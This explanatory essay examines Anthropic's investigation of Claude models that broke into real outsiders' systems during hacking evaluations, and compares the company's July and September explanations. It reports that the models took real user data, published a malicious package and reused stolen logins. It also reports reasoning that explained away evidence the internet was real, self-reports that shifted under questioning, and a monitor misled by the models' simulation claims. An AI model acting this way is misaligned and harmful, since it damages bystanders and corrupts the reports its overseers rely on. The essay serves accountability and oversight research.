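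A company that reads its logs as they arrive may be able to stop an intrusion before anyone needs the logs as evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI now examines its agents' reasoning and actions more closely during training. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

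## Anthropic's two accounts of why Claude entered outside systems: what interpretability added

METR could not re-run the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic still had its models when it discovered that they too had entered outsiders' computer systems. It based its first explanation largely on what the models had written while they worked. Six weeks later, after re-running the models and examining their internal activity, it withdrew much of that explanation.

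### Three break-ins and two explanations

The incidents happened while Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack. Each model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Because Anthropic was testing its own models, it was both the principal and the developer. The organisations whose systems the models entered were bystanders, since nobody had intended the models to interact with them.

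Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, and downloaded its users' data, a mistake much like the one that cut off the neighbour's water. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system after its own target had shut down.

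Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gave the first explanation, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a tendency in the model itself to act against its developer's intentions.) Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their reasoning they mostly treated whatever they found online as part of the exercise. The company thought this belief was arguably reasonable. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, recognised that a company was real and stopped.

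In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic still blamed its operational security but also blamed two faults in the models. The full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, followed on 9 September. It called these faults *biased reasoning*, where a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, where it keeps trying to finish its task even if this could do harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

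| Model | Anthropic's explanation in July | Anthropic's explanation in September |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It saw that the company was real but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise | It assumed it had permission and did not check |
| Mythos 5 | It convinced itself that it was in a simulation | It explained away strong evidence that the internet was real, and its stated belief may not have been genuine |
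| Research model | It stopped once it realised that its target was real | It had earlier misread evidence in favour of continuing, and may have stopped by luck |

The difference matters to the organisations. If the open connection was the whole problem, Anthropic and Irregular could solve it by closing the connection. If the models were also reckless, the organisations could ask what Anthropic had known beforehand. Anthropic had known of milder forms of both faults, which it had reported in the documents it publishes with new models.

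A separate incident also suggests that the internet connection was only part of the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and this affected real people and organisations.

The July explanation suited Anthropic, which used it to contrast its own incidents with OpenAI's. The September explanation is less flattering and therefore more credible, although Anthropic selected the evidence for both.

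### What the affected organisations heard

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and identified all three incidents the next day. On 27 July it tried to notify the three organisations. By 30 July it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

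Unlike Hugging Face, which detected an intruder and then had to find out whose it was, these organisations did not know their systems had been entered, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them. Some waited a long time, as the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered another outsider's system. The company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected.

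Anthropic does not say in either account what the notices contained. An organisation told only that "an AI model accessed your systems during a test" would know much less than one that received a list of the files and the times. In July, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had downloaded users' e-mail addresses, read their chat histories and probably deleted somebody's account. Those users are outsiders too, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone told them.

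A few outsiders worked out part of the story themselves. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, describes how a member of an online group used AI to identify Mythos 5's package, and how public records supported the match. The records show that the library quarantined the package within 18 minutes on 18 July. Anthropic had said the package was available for roughly an hour, then for 90 minutes, and then corrected this to less than an hour. These figures may measure slightly different things. Still, an outsider could use public records to be more exact about the time than the company had been, but not to learn why the model did it.

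Victims do not always want the public to hear about an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some involved American government agencies, and Anthropic notified each one. It left all the organisations unnamed, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to keep names out of a public report, but they don't limit what Anthropic can tell each victim privately.

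### Reading what the models wrote

Anthropic's main method was to read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and the published transcript is 1,022 pages long. Early on, the model wrote that a check against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. Much later, when security scanners installed the package, the model described them as a realistic part of the simulation.

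To test whether this reading was reasonable, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received. Each instance saw one result, without the rest of the transcript, and judged whether it came from a real system. They judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only three points, or 1% of actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

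This comparison is striking but not quite fair to the model. The separate instances had not read that there was no internet access, and somebody who has good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind. Bayes' rule says how much more:

*odds after the evidence* = *odds before* × *strength of sign 1* × *strength of sign 2* × …

Suppose a careful reasoner starts out believing that a simulation is 100 times more likely than the real internet, and that each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven such signs multiply the odds by 2⁷ = 128, which makes the real internet slightly more likely. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs, though they were not independent, because one elaborate simulation could account for many of them. Still, what Anthropic told the model at the start seems to explain only part of the gap.

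The research model did better. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of doubt to be real, while the model itself had labelled 31% as real. It also tested whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically, but it drew the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic warns that models do not put everything they are thinking into the chain of thought. Its August post contains another reason for caution. By April 2026 the company had discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic does not say whether any of the models in the incidents were trained this way.

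Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. After the incidents, Anthropic gave the transcripts to an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classified the activity as harmless based on the model's claims about a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July. An outsider reading such a transcript might do well to read the actions first.

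### Asking the model afterwards

If the neighbour could talk to the agent that cut off his water, he would probably ask it why. Anthropic similarly questioned the model about its run. It stopped the transcript at many chosen points, each time inserting a question as though a person had interrupted and having the model answer.

Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The evidence had not weakened in the meantime. This makes it harder to believe that the model was simply mistaken all along, since it acknowledged the danger most often near the moment it chose the plan.

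The answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the people running the test would not see. Anthropic calls this effect fairly small. The difference suggests that the model may leave out some of its doubts when it expects people to read the answer, as it would when an outsider asks for an explanation.

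In some cases, the model gave a small probability that its actions would cause harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. It had learned nothing new, so at least one of those answers cannot have been an honest report of what it believed.

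Opus 4.7 readily agreed that the company was real, but it had a different difficulty. When asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. The follow-up was a leading question, so the concession may show how Opus 4.7 responds to pressure more than what it had assumed during the attack.

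Anthropic says the method's main weakness is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet. Lawyers for the company and for the victim could each choose wording that produced an answer helpful to their own side.

### Re-running the model with different evidence

In *resampling*, researchers take the transcript up to a certain point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. They then compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the change, so the method does not depend on what the model says about itself. If a model acted because it believed something, changing the evidence for that belief should change what it does.

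| Possible explanation | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 carried on because it thought the internet was simulated | It added signs that the internet was real | The model said so much more often but acted about as often as before |
| Opus 4.7 carried on because it thought it had permission | It added a notice from the company's system refusing access | Actions against the company fell from about 69% of re-runs to 23% |
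| The research model stopped because it recognised a real company | It replaced the company's name with a fictional one | The model never stopped, compared with 5.5% of unedited re-runs |

The Mythos 5 result was the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model said its target might be real in about 11% of re-runs without new evidence and 88% with it. Either way, it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs. In one re-run, the model wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

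But the belief did make some difference. When Anthropic inserted a line stating unmistakably that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the July explanation was partly true, but the model avoided a target only when it had no room to doubt that the target was real, and otherwise carried on.

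Opus 4.7's behavior depended mainly on whether it believed it had permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already identified the company as real. The notice refusing access mostly stopped it, and a firmer instruction from the person running the test stopped it completely. The company could reasonably conclude that a clear statement of what was out of bounds might have kept the model out of its systems.

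Anthropic made that suggestion in July because the original instructions had not said which systems were off limits. The September experiments make it less certain. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A sentence at the start of a run with 1,881 actions might have lost its effect long before it was needed. But it might also have kept the model from starting the attack. The experiments cannot test this because they inserted the reminder when an attack was already under way.

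Re-runs also made the research model's behaviour look less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of these re-runs. If it had the same independent chance of backing away in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

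Bystanders need to know what would have happened if somebody had written clearer instructions or closed a connection, and resampling comes close to showing them. But Anthropic's inserted text and simulated replies could not exactly reproduce the original environment. The transcript also contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern. And AI graders classified most of the results, because there were too many for people to check them all.

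Anthropic also built new exercises in which the models started from scratch. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. This time it was right, because the situation was an exercise, and this is a basic difficulty in testing how a model behaves when it thinks the world is real.

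### Looking inside the model

The two interpretability tools were meant to show whether Mythos 5's words matched what was going on inside it. Both work on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

A *natural language autoencoder* turns a model's activations at one point in the text into a paragraph of English. Like other autoencoders, it learns to compress data and then rebuild it, and the paragraph is the compressed version. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its chain of thought for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's paragraph indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the tool's paragraph described a real payment page that had just loaded.

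The *template lens* is cruder. It scores a word, such as "perhaps", by how closely an activation matches the average activation just before that word in a large collection of text. Mythos 5 used no words for uncertainty in the sentences where it described the environment as simulated, but such words scored highly at 11.6% of positions there, against 8.2% in comparable text.

Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but neither is strong evidence. The autoencoder can produce false output, and the lens gives only a score for a single word. Anthropic regards agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations, but calls these results inconclusive on their own.

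A bigger problem with the 44 is that Anthropic does not report how often the tool produces a "real" signal when a model correctly describes its situation as a simulation. If it did so 15% of the time, about 35 of the 234 actions would carry the signal by mistake, and 44 would not be very surprising. A model can also represent the idea that a page is real without believing it, much as a reader can follow the events of a novel without thinking they happened.

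Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers where the model called its actions harmless, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a possible innocent explanation, that the model was writing an argument for carrying on and the tool described the text accurately. The research model's results did include a comparison. These descriptions appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and did not appear reliably when it admitted that the targets were real and stopped.

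Interpretability therefore added less to the September explanation than the other methods did. The conclusion would probably have been much the same without it, because the re-runs had already shown that Mythos 5's actions did not follow its stated beliefs. Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That position is uncomfortable after July but understandable, since people know some of the ways a written reason can mislead and are still learning how interpretability tools fail.

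### How often written reasons leave out the cause

Nobody knows for certain what drove the models in these incidents, so nobody can calculate how often their stated reasons were faithful. Researchers can measure faithfulness in controlled experiments, where they introduce the cause themselves. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

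Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. When the hint was a message about unauthorised access to the answers, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty.

Those models are old, and a hint in a quiz is a much simpler cause than anything in a run of 1,881 actions. But newer models still leave things out, and Anthropic cites its own tests of Mythos 5 as evidence.

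A transcript that contains no bad motive is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Re-runs may also become less informative. Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

### A decision that people made

A model's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a rationale can help auditors trace a model's behaviour to its training, even if the model produced it after the fact. When they trained three small models on examples that broke social norms, the models began to justify their choices by self-interest instead of safety. Their point about training is a good one, but they also make the broader claim that accountability depends on the explanation an actor offers, not on processes that nobody can observe. That seems wrong for an outsider who wants to know what caused the harm.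 American courts do not accept it from public bodies either, which have to defend a decision on the grounds they actually used.

Anthropic re-examined Mythos 5's training because the model had talked about simulations. Models practise on many tasks with mock websites, and in about 0.025% of its practice runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website was fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained this way may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training does not appear to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic found no single root cause.

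Anthropic did find a relevant decision by its own staff. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on some early exercises designed to teach it where to stop, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other was trained without these exercises, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake made on imperfect information.

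A later experiment supports this. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of the model with a broader set of such exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4. The experiment used twelve simulated situations and an AI grader, so it cannot show that the exercises would have prevented the incident.

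The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered cannot learn for certain what the model "believed", but it can learn that people at Anthropic chose between two accounts, what they knew at the time, and why they preferred one. This may be the most useful part of the explanation for the company, because it can ask whether those reasons were good enough.

### Who can run the tests

An outsider today can hope for tests of rival explanations. The real company whose systems Opus 4.7 entered could ask whether the model would have stopped if its instructions had set clear limits, and receive a percentage with a list of reservations. It could not run the test itself. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript but kept the others private to protect the victims. Re-running a model requires access to it, and the interpretability tools also need its activations, which normally only Anthropic can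 provide.

The landlord's neighbour would be worse off than any of these companies. The model's developer could run the tests if the software firm sent it the log, but the neighbour's two days without water would give it little reason to run them.

An independent investigator could run them on victims' behalf. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's list of updates included no report on the Claude incidents as of 23 November, and there was no sign of one in the news by early December. A report may still exist, because the list omits METR's August investigation of OpenAI's agents.

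In October, METR did publish a related review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the kind of access promised for the incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

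Explaining a small credit-scoring model's decision requires none of this. In the earlier phone contract example, the customer's unpaid bill lowered her score by exactly 15 points. Anyone with the formula and her data gets the same answer, whether they work for the scoring firm or for her. They do not have to ask the program for its reasons or guess what happened inside it.

Mythos 5 has no such formula that a person could follow. In re-runs from the same transcript, it acted outside the test environment only some of the time, so even a perfect experiment could show only how much a change would have altered the odds. The formula does not explain everything either. The customer may still want to know why it deducts 15 points for an unpaid bill, and only the people who chose that number can tell her. But she can check what the program did with her data, while the organisations whose systems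 Claude entered have to rely on experiments by the company that trained it.
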